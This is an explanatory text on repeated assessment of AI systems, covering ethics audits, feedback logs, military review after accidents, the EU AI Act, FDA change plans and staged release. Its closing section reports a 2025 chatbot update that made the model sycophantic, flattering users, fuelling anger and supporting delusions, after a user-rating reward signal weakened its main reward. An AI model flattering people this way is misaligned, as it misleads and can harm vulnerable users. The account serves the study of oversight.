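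In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for twelve months as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit. The main difficulties were familiar problems of running a large company, whereas much earlier writing on the subject had concentrated on ways to measure or display a model's behaviour. AstraZeneca's departments made many decisions independently, which made the same standards hard to apply everywhere. Staff had to decide which systems the audit should cover, explain it to colleagues and persuade them to change how they worked. Measuring what the audit achieved was also difficult.

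An audit's coverage depends on what counts as AI. Suppose a hospital audits "AI systems" and one ward uses a spreadsheet that adds up five readings and ranks the patients. If the staff decide that the spreadsheet isn't AI, nobody will audit it, although a mistake in it could harm patients in the same way as a mistake in the alert tool.

The AstraZeneca case is good evidence that a large company can carry out an ethics audit, and of the obstacles involved. It is weaker evidence that auditing makes AI systems safer, since it covers one willing company over one year. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral research. A single audit goes out of date, as any assessment does. Mökander and Floridi have argued that auditing should be continuous, but a company that needed a year for its first audit may be reluctant to start another.

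### FeedbackLogs

An audit report may record a complaint without showing whether it changed anything. To address this, Barker, Kallina and colleagues proposed in *FeedbackLogs* (2023) that developers add a FeedbackLog to a machine-learning system's ordinary documentation. The log starts with a description of the system, written before anyone asks for comments. Each later record shows how the developers collected a comment, what the person said, which changes the developers considered, and what effect the chosen change had. A final summary describes the resulting system.

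A record for the alert tool might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| How the company asked | An engineer interviewed six night nurses after the response rate fell to 40% |
| What the nurses said | The tool sends a warning for almost every patient who returns from dialysis |
| Changes considered | Switch off warnings for four hours after dialysis; add dialysis times to the model; do nothing |
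| Decision and reason | Add dialysis times, because two of the 80 patients concerned were really deteriorating |
| Effect | Dialysis warnings fell from 80 to 15 a month, and the new version found both patients when tested on the old records |

The rejected options are as useful as the chosen one because an engineer who later considers switching off the warnings can see why her predecessors decided against it. An auditor can also pick ten complaints at random and try to trace each one to a change or a refusal. If eight can't be traced to either, the auditor has found a feedback gap that a satisfaction survey might miss.

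Still, a log contains only what people were asked about and were willing to say. Nurses who fear managers will blame them for ignoring warnings may keep quiet about dialysis. A company could also fill its log with easy changes, such as a larger font, and leave out costly requests. Letting somebody outside the company add entries would help.

### What should change after a first accident

Most rules require a repeat review only when the system changes. Jonathan Kwik, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, points out that a new review may also be needed when the system has not changed.

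Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, illustrates this with a hypothetical month-long operation in which autonomous drones mistakenly kill several civilians. The drones misread a pattern in the region's traditional clothing, but only from a particular angle, so testers missed the error even though they had checked the drones against typical local clothing. Several platoons have similar accidents, and each commander can easily assume that his own is an isolated malfunction.

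States that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would break international law. Many people see this as a check done once, before adoption. Some states repeat it after they modify a weapon, and a 2023 US directive also requires a new review if the mission, the surroundings or the enemy's countermeasures change substantially. None of these conditions applied to the drones, because the fault was there from the start and the region had not changed. Kwik calls this an "epistemic transformation", meaning that only people's knowledge of the system changed.

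Kwik's answer has two parts. One is *Iterative Review*, in which legal reviewers treat every approval as provisional. They keep collecting data after the weapon enters service, without waiting for complaints, and can revise the approval at once. In the drone case, Kwik thinks the reviewers would probably not find the weapon unlawful everywhere, and might instead forbid its use in regions where many people wear clothing with such patterns. But an institution would probably need more than a month to reach that decision, and the drones would keep killing civilians in the meantime.

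The second part, *Iterative Assessment in Deployment*, therefore gives duties to the people using the weapon. They must find out whom their attacks have harmed, share reports with other units and with their superiors, and change their plans when they see a pattern.

Platoons need to share accident reports because a pattern is hard to detect from a single accident. Suppose that half of the people the drones observe are local civilians, and that the drones' mistakes are unrelated to who is in view. One mistaken attack would then hit a local civilian half the time, so a commander who knows of only one such accident has little reason to suspect a pattern. If six platoons pool their reports and all six accidents involved local civilians, the probability of that by chance is one in 64. The commanders still don't know about the clothing, but they have good reason to suspect that the accidents are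 related.

Kwik then compares four commanders who have seen the pooled reports:

- Commander A stops using the drones.
- Commander B orders more surveillance and uses them only if no local civilians are in the area.
- Commander C uses them only for defence, where no local civilians are present.
- Commander D uses them if nobody in view is wearing distinctive local clothing.

Kwik considers the first three responses reasonable and the fourth unreasonable. Commander D has guessed the cause correctly, but the reports show only that the victims were local civilians. The drones might have reacted to the victims' height, way of walking or tools. A reasonable commander would assume the broadest plausible explanation and take precautions that cover all of it until engineers know more. Commanders whose drones have never made a mistake must respond too, because their drones run on the same algorithm.

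The same reasoning applies to the hospital alert tool. If it misses two patients who have just come back from dialysis, the ward should resume hourly checks for all dialysis patients. Limiting the checks to those with low blood pressure would rely on a guess about the cause. Other hospitals using that version should also resume hourly checks for dialysis patients, even if they have had no such cases.

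In a second hypothetical case, a language model helps officers choose targets. Officers under pressure write hurried messages, and the model responds by putting speed ahead of accuracy. After a month, an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilians. Kwik thinks the officers should suspend the system immediately, since they can't tell which answers to trust. Even if engineers find the cause, he would rather retire the system and test it extensively than tell officers to avoid certain words, because a model that reacts to urgency may also react to anger or desperation.

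Military doctrine already includes much of this. For example, NATO's procedure for selecting targets ends with an assessment phase. But Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, which found that the United States puts too few resources into collecting data after attacks. The data are often incomplete, and most assessments focus on whether the attack achieved its military aim, with little attention to civilian harm.

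A commander who wants to avoid blame may also prefer not to receive reports of risks. Kwik notes that a commander who did not know of a risk would lack the state of mind needed for criminal liability. Once reports arrive, carrying on as before becomes much harder to defend. Kwik assumes that users act in good faith, so his argument does not cover this problem. In practice, someone other than the commander should have the duty to collect the reports.

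Kwik presents his framework as good practice and does not claim that the law already requires all of it. His cases are invented, so they show how the framework would work but do not measure how many lives it might save.

### CENTRY and automatic risk estimates

Reviews by people are weeks or months apart. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose software that would update its estimate of a system's risk after every interaction.

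CENTRY defines risk as expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all outcomes. It divides this total among the system's data, hardware and model, each of which has a risk budget that it should not exceed. CENTRY can't observe these risks directly, so it estimates how much each source contributes from the system's inputs, its outputs and what happens next, without looking inside the system.

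The software repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. *Predict:* it forecasts the next interaction.
2. *Surprise:* it compares the forecast with what happened. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that CENTRY gave to the actual event. An event with a forecast probability of 50% scores 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6.
3. *Explain:* it updates its estimates of the three risks. If a rating is too high, CENTRY can intervene, for example by restricting a dataset, reducing computing power or switching to a safer model.
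4. *Learn:* it adjusts its own forecasting model and its rules for intervening.

Suppose CENTRY predicts that the alert tool will send about 12 warnings a night, but the tool sends 25 after the laboratory changes its machine. The surprise scores rise. If the pattern resembles earlier cases of faulty data, CENTRY raises its rating for the data and might stop the tool from using lactate readings until somebody checks them. The hospital would learn of the change that night rather than at a scheduled review, which might be two months away.

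Banerjee and Raju stress that surprise and danger are different. An unexpected event may be harmless, and if the alert tool has missed more women than men since its first day, CENTRY may predict this harm perfectly. The ratings therefore also depend on a database of past cases in which people have found evidence linking a behaviour to a cause. New cases remain provisional until further evidence supports them. This should reduce the risk of CENTRY learning from its own mistakes in a self-reinforcing loop, but it also means that people still have to investigate.

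Banerjee and Raju prove a long series of mathematical results about when the method works. One concerns how much data CENTRY needs to tell which of two sources has caused a problem:

number of observations ≥ 8 ÷ (size of the change ÷ size of the noise)² × ln(7 ÷ accepted chance of error)

If the change is as large as the random noise in one observation, and a 5% chance of error is acceptable, 40 observations are enough. If the change is a quarter as large, CENTRY needs 633. The result holds only if the observations are independent, a single source has changed, and the two sources leave clearly different traces. The alert tool scores the same patient every hour, so a day's 24 scores contain much less information than 24 independent observations. A new laboratory machine and a badly retrained model might produce the same rise in warnings.

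A good rating does not guarantee that people are safe. Another result shows that the chance of the true risk exceeding its budget is at most the sum of two chances: that the rating is too high, and that the rating looks acceptable while the true risk is too high. If these are 3% and 2%, the chance of exceeding the budget is at most 5%. CENTRY can try to control the first by intervening. To find the second, somebody has to compare its ratings with real harm, which requires the reviews that CENTRY was supposed to speed up.

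The three sources also leave out the nurses. In the earlier example, errors rose sixfold partly because nurses caught fewer of them. Banerjee and Raju call their division a restricted first approximation and allow for more components, such as human oversight, which a hospital would need to add before relying on the total.

CENTRY is still mainly a theory. Banerjee and Raju list their contributions as a model, a way to regulate systems with it, and mathematical guarantees. They add an illustrative example but list no trial on a deployed system. They say several of the conditions for the guarantees are strong, and that users would have to show they hold in each application.

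### Cost, fatigue and values that resist measurement

Repeated assessment takes time from people who have other work. Kwik accepts that Iterative Review would burden states with few resources, and that investigating civilian harm after every attack could divert surveillance aircraft and staff from other tasks. He suggests that manufacturers build recording into their systems, like the flight recorders in aircraft. This would make data easier to collect, but people would still need time to read it.

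A hospital's review workload grows with the number of AI tools it uses. Reviewing 30 tools every three months means 120 reviews a year. At ten hours each, they take 1,200 hours, well over half of one nurse's working year. Heijnen and colleagues assume that riskier systems need more extensive moral consideration, which would let the hospital spend less time on a tool that schedules cleaning. This is sensible, but the hospital must also check that each tool still belongs in its risk category if its use changes. For example, managers might start using the cleaning schedule to decide which beds can take new patients.

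Reviewers can also stop paying attention, as Bainbridge's argument about monitoring suggests. Someone who has found nothing wrong in eleven reviews may copy the previous answers into the twelfth. A hospital could make routine checks short and save full reviews for serious events. It could also put a few known errors into the records to see whether reviewers find them.

Frequent reviews may favour whatever is easy to count. In 2021, Lu and colleagues suggested, among other practices, risk assessments that adapt over time and software that keeps validating a system in use. They said teams would find both difficult to use for ethical risks that are hard to quantify. The interviews show a similar imbalance. Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21, while respect for human rights, diversity and autonomy came up in only three.

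A hospital can count missed patients every week, but it can't measure in the same way whether patients feel like objects under surveillance. If the quarterly report includes only the count, managers may gradually forget about how patients feel. People may also struggle to say what they value. Heijnen and colleagues point out that judgements of right and wrong often begin as emotional reactions, and suggest using scenarios or virtual reality to help people reflect on them. For the alert tool, a reviewer could describe a night on the ward to former patients each year and ask what would trouble them. Their answers would not produce a trend line, but the hospital could report them beside the figures.

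### The first victims

A more serious objection is that learning from accidents seems to accept the harm done in the first one. The drones' first victims gain nothing from the restrictions that protect others later.

Kwik replies that nobody can prevent every initial accident, and that it would be unfair to expect users to foresee what they could not have known. The law of armed conflict aims to reduce suffering overall, so people should act as soon as a risk becomes knowable. He intends his framework to supplement testing and legal review before use, without replacing either. He says that refusing to authorise a system remains the most effective way to reduce its risk. His argument covers systems that a reasonable decision-maker has already approved on the available evidence.

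This is a good answer to someone who would dismiss the accidents as bad luck and carry on, but it doesn't show that the army was entitled to use the drones in the first place. That depends on what the drones were expected to achieve, what the alternatives were and how many unknown faults the testers had reason to expect. An army that plans to learn from its mistakes might also be tempted to test less beforehand, since it can promise to correct whatever goes wrong.

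Designers can also learn from failures that harm no one. Kwik cites US Army doctrine that units can prevent civilian casualties by learning from near misses as well as from accidents. On the alert tool's ward, a nurse may notice a patient's laboured breathing although the tool has sent no warning. If the patient recovers, usually nobody records the missed warning. If the nurse reports it, the company learns about a fault that might otherwise be discovered only after a death.

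## Laws that require monitoring and control of changes

A company that promises to keep reviewing its product can stop when money is short. EU law makes much of this review a legal duty. US law lets medical device makers agree on future changes with the regulator in advance.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These fall into two groups: systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. The alert tool would almost certainly belong to the second group.

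Article 9 requires the provider to run risk management as "a continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, add any that appear in data from use, and take measures against them. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information. A hospital therefore remains responsible for a shortage of night nurses, even if the shortage makes its AI tool unsafe.

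Data on how a system performs in use come from *post-market monitoring*. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" these data for as long as the system is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The company behind the alert tool could not simply wait for complaints. But the article provides only that deployers "may" supply data, so it does not by itself entitle the company to a hospital's records.

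Deployers have duties of their own, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out three levels in its fifth paragraph:

- The hospital must monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions for use and, "where relevant", inform the provider.
- If it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use.
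- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (the self-reinforcing data loop). Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such learning as automatic adaptation. Engineers retrain the alert tool by hand and release each version separately, so the company could argue that this rule does not apply. The loop would still operate through the hospital records used for retraining. Article 10, on training data, partly addresses this by requiring providers to look for such biases.

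Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

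### One fault, from the ward to the authority

The Act does not personally require a nurse who notices the alert tool's false warnings after dialysis to report them. Her hospital must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the hospital decides how complaints reach them.

If the hospital sees the false warnings as a nuisance, only the lowest level of duty in Article 26 applies, and the hospital might decide that they are not "relevant" enough to pass on. If it does report them, the company must consider the report in its monitoring but can leave the tool unchanged if it concludes that it still complies. The feedback gap can therefore remain at the stage where most faults first appear.

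If a hospital analyst checks the dismissed warnings and finds that some of those patients were deteriorating, the hospital has reason to suspect a risk. It must then inform the company and the authority and stop using the tool. Article 20 requires the company to investigate the causes with the hospital. Suspending the tool protects dialysis patients but removes warnings that help the other patients on the ward, so a hospital that values the tool may be tempted to keep calling the problem a nuisance rather than a risk.

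If nobody checks and a dialysis patient dies after a nurse dismisses a correct warning, the death may be a *serious incident* even if the provider blames the nurse, because the definition includes harm that a system leads to indirectly. The hospital must tell the provider "immediately", which the Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that if the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the hospital.

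The *Serious incident guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, states that the provider normally has to notify the authority. Article 73 sets a general limit of 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if it needs more time to investigate.

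Because the alert tool is a medical device, the company would instead report the death under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which also allows ten days. Taylor Wessing notes that for medical devices, the AI Act requires a report only when an incident infringes fundamental rights. If the investigation found that the tool also missed women more often than men, the company might have to file a second report, under the AI Act, about possible discrimination. Someone would have to make sure that readers of the two reports knew they concerned the same model.

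The company must inform the authority before altering the tool in any way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. An engineer who retrained the model and deleted the old version could destroy evidence. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification under the AI Act, and it must also notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes one aim of reporting as giving authorities early warning of harmful patterns.

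The company then returns to Article 9, adds dialysis to its list of risks and plans a correction. If it adds dialysis times as a model input, it must also decide whether the change is a substantial modification.

### The timetable after the 2026 Omnibus

None of the high-risk duties has yet taken effect. They were due to start in August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and changed some of their content. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

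| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where existing product law can replace some high-risk duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for post-market monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
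| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) gives the same start dates and advises companies not to count on another extension. The postponement formally covers Articles 9, 15 and 26. Articles 43, 72 and 73 are in other parts of the Act, but they rely on the postponed rules to define which systems are high-risk and what those systems must achieve, so in practice they can hardly operate until those rules apply.

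The duties for the alert tool may also become narrower. The Commission can limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where medical-device law gives equal or better protection, which could spare the company from documenting the same risk twice. That power does not cover Articles 26, 72 and 73, so the hospital would still have to report faults.

Older systems get a further exemption. If the company lawfully sells one copy of the alert tool before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2030 to comply. The exemption spares companies from recertifying products that work well, but it also gives them a reason to leave faults uncorrected. Correcting the dialysis problem might make the exempt tool subject to the whole Act, although medical-device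 law would still apply and might require the correction.

### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software such as the alert tool. A manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining required a new authorisation, a hospital might use an outdated model for months while the manufacturer prepared its application.

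In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. A manufacturer can choose to submit a plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

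A plan has three parts. The alert tool's might cover yearly retraining:

| Part of the plan | What the company would write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Once a year, retrain the model on recent records from the same kinds of ward, with the same inputs and the same purpose |
| Modification protocol | Test the new version on records kept out of training. Release it only if it misses no more than 12% of deteriorating women or men, the two rates differ by no more than two points, and false warnings do not increase. Tell hospitals what has changed and monitor the results |
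| Impact assessment | Compare the benefits and risks of the new and old versions. For example, retraining may suit older patients better but make scores less reliable for patients on beta-blockers, so the company tests that group separately |

Suppose the company includes readings from the hospital's new laboratory machine in the yearly retraining. The new version misses 11% of women and 10% of men and sends no more false warnings than before. This update is within the plan, so the company can release it. If the new version missed 14% of women, the company would have to keep the old one or try again.

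Adding dialysis times would be outside the plan, which allows only the existing inputs. The change would affect which patients trigger warnings, so the company would probably need a new authorisation, even if the correction was obviously sensible. Such plans speed up only the changes that designers expected before release, but nurses often report things that nobody expected. The company could write a broader plan that allowed any new input, but the FDA would then have little basis for judging an input's effects in advance.

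The main advantage is that the company must set its limits before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has spent six months on a new version may persuade itself that missing 14% of women is acceptable. Tests on stored records cannot show how nurses will respond to the new pattern of warnings, so the company also needs to monitor the wards after each release.

### The voluntary NIST framework

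The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, has no legal force of its own. It groups an organisation's work into four functions. Under *govern*, the organisation sets policies and responsibilities. Under *map*, it describes the system and its setting, under *measure* it assesses the risks, and under *manage* it decides what to do about them. The organisation repeats this work throughout the system's life.

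The framework covers a wider range of feedback than the EU duties do. Under it, organisations should give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against results, and include what they learn in their evaluations. They should also assess the feedback and regularly incorporate it into the system's design. Under this advice, the hospital would give relatives a form for reporting what they notice, and the company's designers would see these reports as well as the hospital's statistics.

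Under the AI Act, a patient's daughter could complain to an authority if she believed someone had broken the law, but she may know only that something seemed wrong, and Article 72 does not require the company to ask her about it. If the company ignores the NIST framework, there is no authority she can complain to about that.

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommended that developers of the most capable models start from the NIST framework because it was the most detailed approach ready for use. They also warned that organisations could find it hard to decide which activities mattered most. NIST had a catalogue of about 1,000 specific measures for cybersecurity, but AI had no equivalent. They found that the voluntary commitments leading AI companies made in July 2023 could have covered monitoring after release and incident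 response more fully, which are also the areas where a company is most likely to learn of problems with a product it already sells.

### The case for legal duties

Managers cannot easily dismiss an employee's request when it rests on a legal duty. An engineer who wants three weeks to investigate dialysis warnings can cite Article 72, but might have to wait until after the next launch if the only support were a voluntary framework. Breaches of many of the high-risk duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

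Monitoring by the provider can also reveal faults that no single hospital could find. A small hospital has too few deteriorating patients to show whether the tool misses women more often than men, but twenty small hospitals together may have enough. The provider is well placed to combine their records if the hospitals agree to share them.

Reports to the authority provide another route if the company does nothing. However, this argument rests on reasoning, because nobody can measure the effects of the EU's high-risk duties before they begin. Medical-device laws have required incident reports for much longer, but a reporting duty does not guarantee that people recognise an incident or describe it usefully.

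### Self-assessment and missing skills

Providers largely assess themselves. According to the Omnibus's preamble, the rules on outside assessment bodies currently apply to only one of the listed high-risk uses, biometric systems such as face recognition. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can carry out its own conformity assessment. It also writes its own monitoring plan and is the first to judge whether an update is substantial. It may decide that its system does only preparatory work and so is not high-risk, but it must document and register that decision, and an authority can overrule it.

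Self-assessment is defensible on practical grounds because the provider knows the system best and there may not be enough qualified outsiders to examine every update. Authorities can ask for the documents and investigate later, but they need a reason to do so, and a company that monitors its product badly will produce few reports of problems. The alert tool has a stronger safeguard than the recruitment software because an outside body assesses it under medical-device law.

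A nurse can recognise a false warning but cannot easily tell that the tool has become less accurate for one group of patients. Article 26 requires the hospital, as the deployer, to monitor the tool on the basis of the company's instructions. If these call for staff to check that warnings arrive on time but do not mention dialysis, the hospital could follow them carefully and still miss the loss of accuracy.

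The Omnibus has also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. EU lawmakers argued that the old duty burdened small firms especially. Competent people must still oversee high-risk systems, under a separate requirement, but a rural hospital may have nobody who can judge whether its overseer is competent. Instructions that list which patients to check, such as those returning from dialysis, would help more than a general course on AI.

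### The disputed line for a substantial modification

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, discusses cases where it is unclear whether a change counts as a substantial modification. In one, a personnel department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in a recruitment tool, using settings that the seller provided. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. A hospital's IT staff do much the same when they raise the alert tool's threshold. If this counted as a substantial modification, the hospital would become the provider of the modified tool and take on a provider's duties. CERRE adds that the Act does not appear to oblige an organisation that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

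Another of its examples concerns several AI systems in one hospital. System A estimates the risk of surgery, and System C uses that estimate to set its threshold for warning of deterioration after the operation. The maker of System A releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients and falls within a change plan declared in advance. Judged alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But it changes what a "high-risk" score means, so System C may become less reliable even though System C itself is unchanged. Article 72 requires providers to analyse such interactions where relevant, but the maker of System C may not know that System A has changed.

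Changes are even harder to assess in general-purpose assistants, because there is no initial conformity assessment for one intended purpose to compare them with. A personnel officer might use an assistant to summarise applications, then to compare candidates, and eventually to rank them, without anyone deciding to buy a recruitment tool.

CERRE wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical software already does, and to keep routine updates outside the rules so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series, and companies like these would benefit from lenient rules, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own. The argument still has merit, because a full reassessment for each small correction would delay those that protect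 patients. EU product guidance already lets companies reuse tests for aspects of a product that a modification has not affected, which makes stricter rules less burdensome.

A lenient threshold can let small changes add up to a large one. Suppose the company accepts any update that raises the share of missed patients by no more than half a percentage point over the previous version. After eight updates, the tool could go from missing 10% of deteriorating patients to missing 14%, although no single update looked serious. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to companies' work. An easier safeguard would be to compare every new version with the one that passed the original assessment.

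## Releasing in stages and learning from use

Supporters of staged release argue that only real use can reveal some risks, such as how nurses will respond to a new pattern of warnings. They therefore want to release a system to a few users first and to be able to reverse the release easily.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British researcher David Collingridge described a problem with controlling technology. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are obvious, businesses, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He noted that when cars were new, a British Royal Commission thought their most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

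In the alert tool's first month, the hospital could drop it and lose nothing. Three years later, the ward has cut staff and rounds, and newer nurses have never worked without the tool. By then the hospital knows far more about the tool's faults, but switching it off would leave patients less safe than they were before it arrived.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting, so he advised decision-makers to prefer options they could correct quickly and cheaply. Staged release follows this advice by keeping the number of users small while the company is still learning about the system's effects. Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency, though. Companies can foresee some effects well before release, and software is easier to replace than a road network, at least until people have reorganised their work around it.

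### Technology as a social experiment

Van de Poel (2016), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing one is an experiment on society, even if the company thinks of it as a product launch. Van de Poel borrows four principles from medical ethics and derives 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment. The main ones are:

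- *Avoiding harm:* there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. The people in charge monitor the effects, contain the risks, scale up gradually, and are able and willing to stop.
- *Doing good:* society can reasonably expect to benefit, and it is clear who is responsible for running, changing and stopping the experiment.
- *Respecting autonomy:* people know that they are taking part, can influence the experiment and can leave it. A democratically legitimate body has approved it.
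- *Justice:* risks and benefits fall fairly, vulnerable people get extra protection, and those responsible can reverse any harm or compensate for it.

Van de Poel's conditions require much more than a gradual release. A company could introduce the alert tool one ward at a time and still not meet the conditions, because patients never learned of the trial or because a test on old records would have revealed the same faults. He does not require everyone's individual consent, which would be hard to obtain for a technology that affects a whole population.

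### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of staged release *iterative deployment*. In July 2026, it argued that test conditions never perfectly match actual use and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A developer should therefore combine testing with limited, monitored use, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or return to an earlier version. It should turn the failures it observes into new tests and safeguards before giving more people access.

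Releasing in stages works better when each model is similar to the last. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had once expected advanced AI to arrive in one sudden leap, and had therefore treated its early model GPT-2 with unusual caution. It now saw progress as continuous, so that people could learn from each system how to make the next one safe. But if a new model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, experience with the earlier ones is a much weaker guide.

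### Exposure, monitoring, thresholds and rollback

A staged release of the alert tool might look like this:

| Stage | Who is exposed | What staff monitor | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months of silent running | Nobody, because the tool stores its scores and sends no warnings | Patients the tool would have missed | It misses no more than 12% of women or men |
| Three months on one ward | 28 patients at a time | How nurses respond, and which errors they catch | Nurses catch at least 85% of the tool's errors |
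| Six months on four wards | About 110 patients at a time | The same, plus complaints from patients and relatives | Both limits hold on every ward |
| General release | Patients at every hospital that buys the tool | The same | Reviews continue |

A simple formula shows what each part of the mechanism contributes:

people harmed before withdrawal = people exposed × chance of harm per person per day × days until withdrawal

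Exposure limits reduce the number of people exposed, and monitoring reduces the number of days they are exposed. A threshold agreed in advance also saves time, because staff don't have to argue about whether the results are bad enough to act on. *Rollback* means returning to the previous version, which must still work. On the ward, the previous version is a nurse making hourly rounds, so the hospital can roll back only if it still has enough nurses to make them.

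A small release stage, such as a trial on one ward, mostly reveals common faults, so finding no problems there is only weak evidence that rare faults are absent. If a fault harms one in 500 deteriorating patients, the chance of seeing it at least once among 100 such patients is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. The chance reaches 95% only after about 1,500 patients, and by then the fault will have harmed three of them on average.

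Thresholds can also concern what a model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run that it had paused until new requirements were in place.

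In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it was giving the model first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying users "over the coming days". Stages this short can reveal only faults that appear quickly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In April 2025 the company released an update that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing the user. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described reports that it had also supported delusions.

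OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the likely cause. The company trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

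OpenAI had already tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. Managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

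The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI detected the problem and rolled back the update quickly, but almost all users had received it by then. If the update led one user in 100,000 to make a harmful decision, that would be 5,000 people among 500 million users. Limiting the update to 1% of users over the weekend would have reduced that number to 50. But keeping the release small for longer would have helped only if OpenAI had measured more than whether users liked the answers.

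OpenAI also didn't need a public release to learn about this risk. It had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the intended ones. OpenAI had an ethical requirement but no test for it. The release therefore fails van de Poel's condition that there must be no other reasonable way to learn about the risk.

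OpenAI learned from use that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. A test for flattery would have missed this change.

### The long-horizon model

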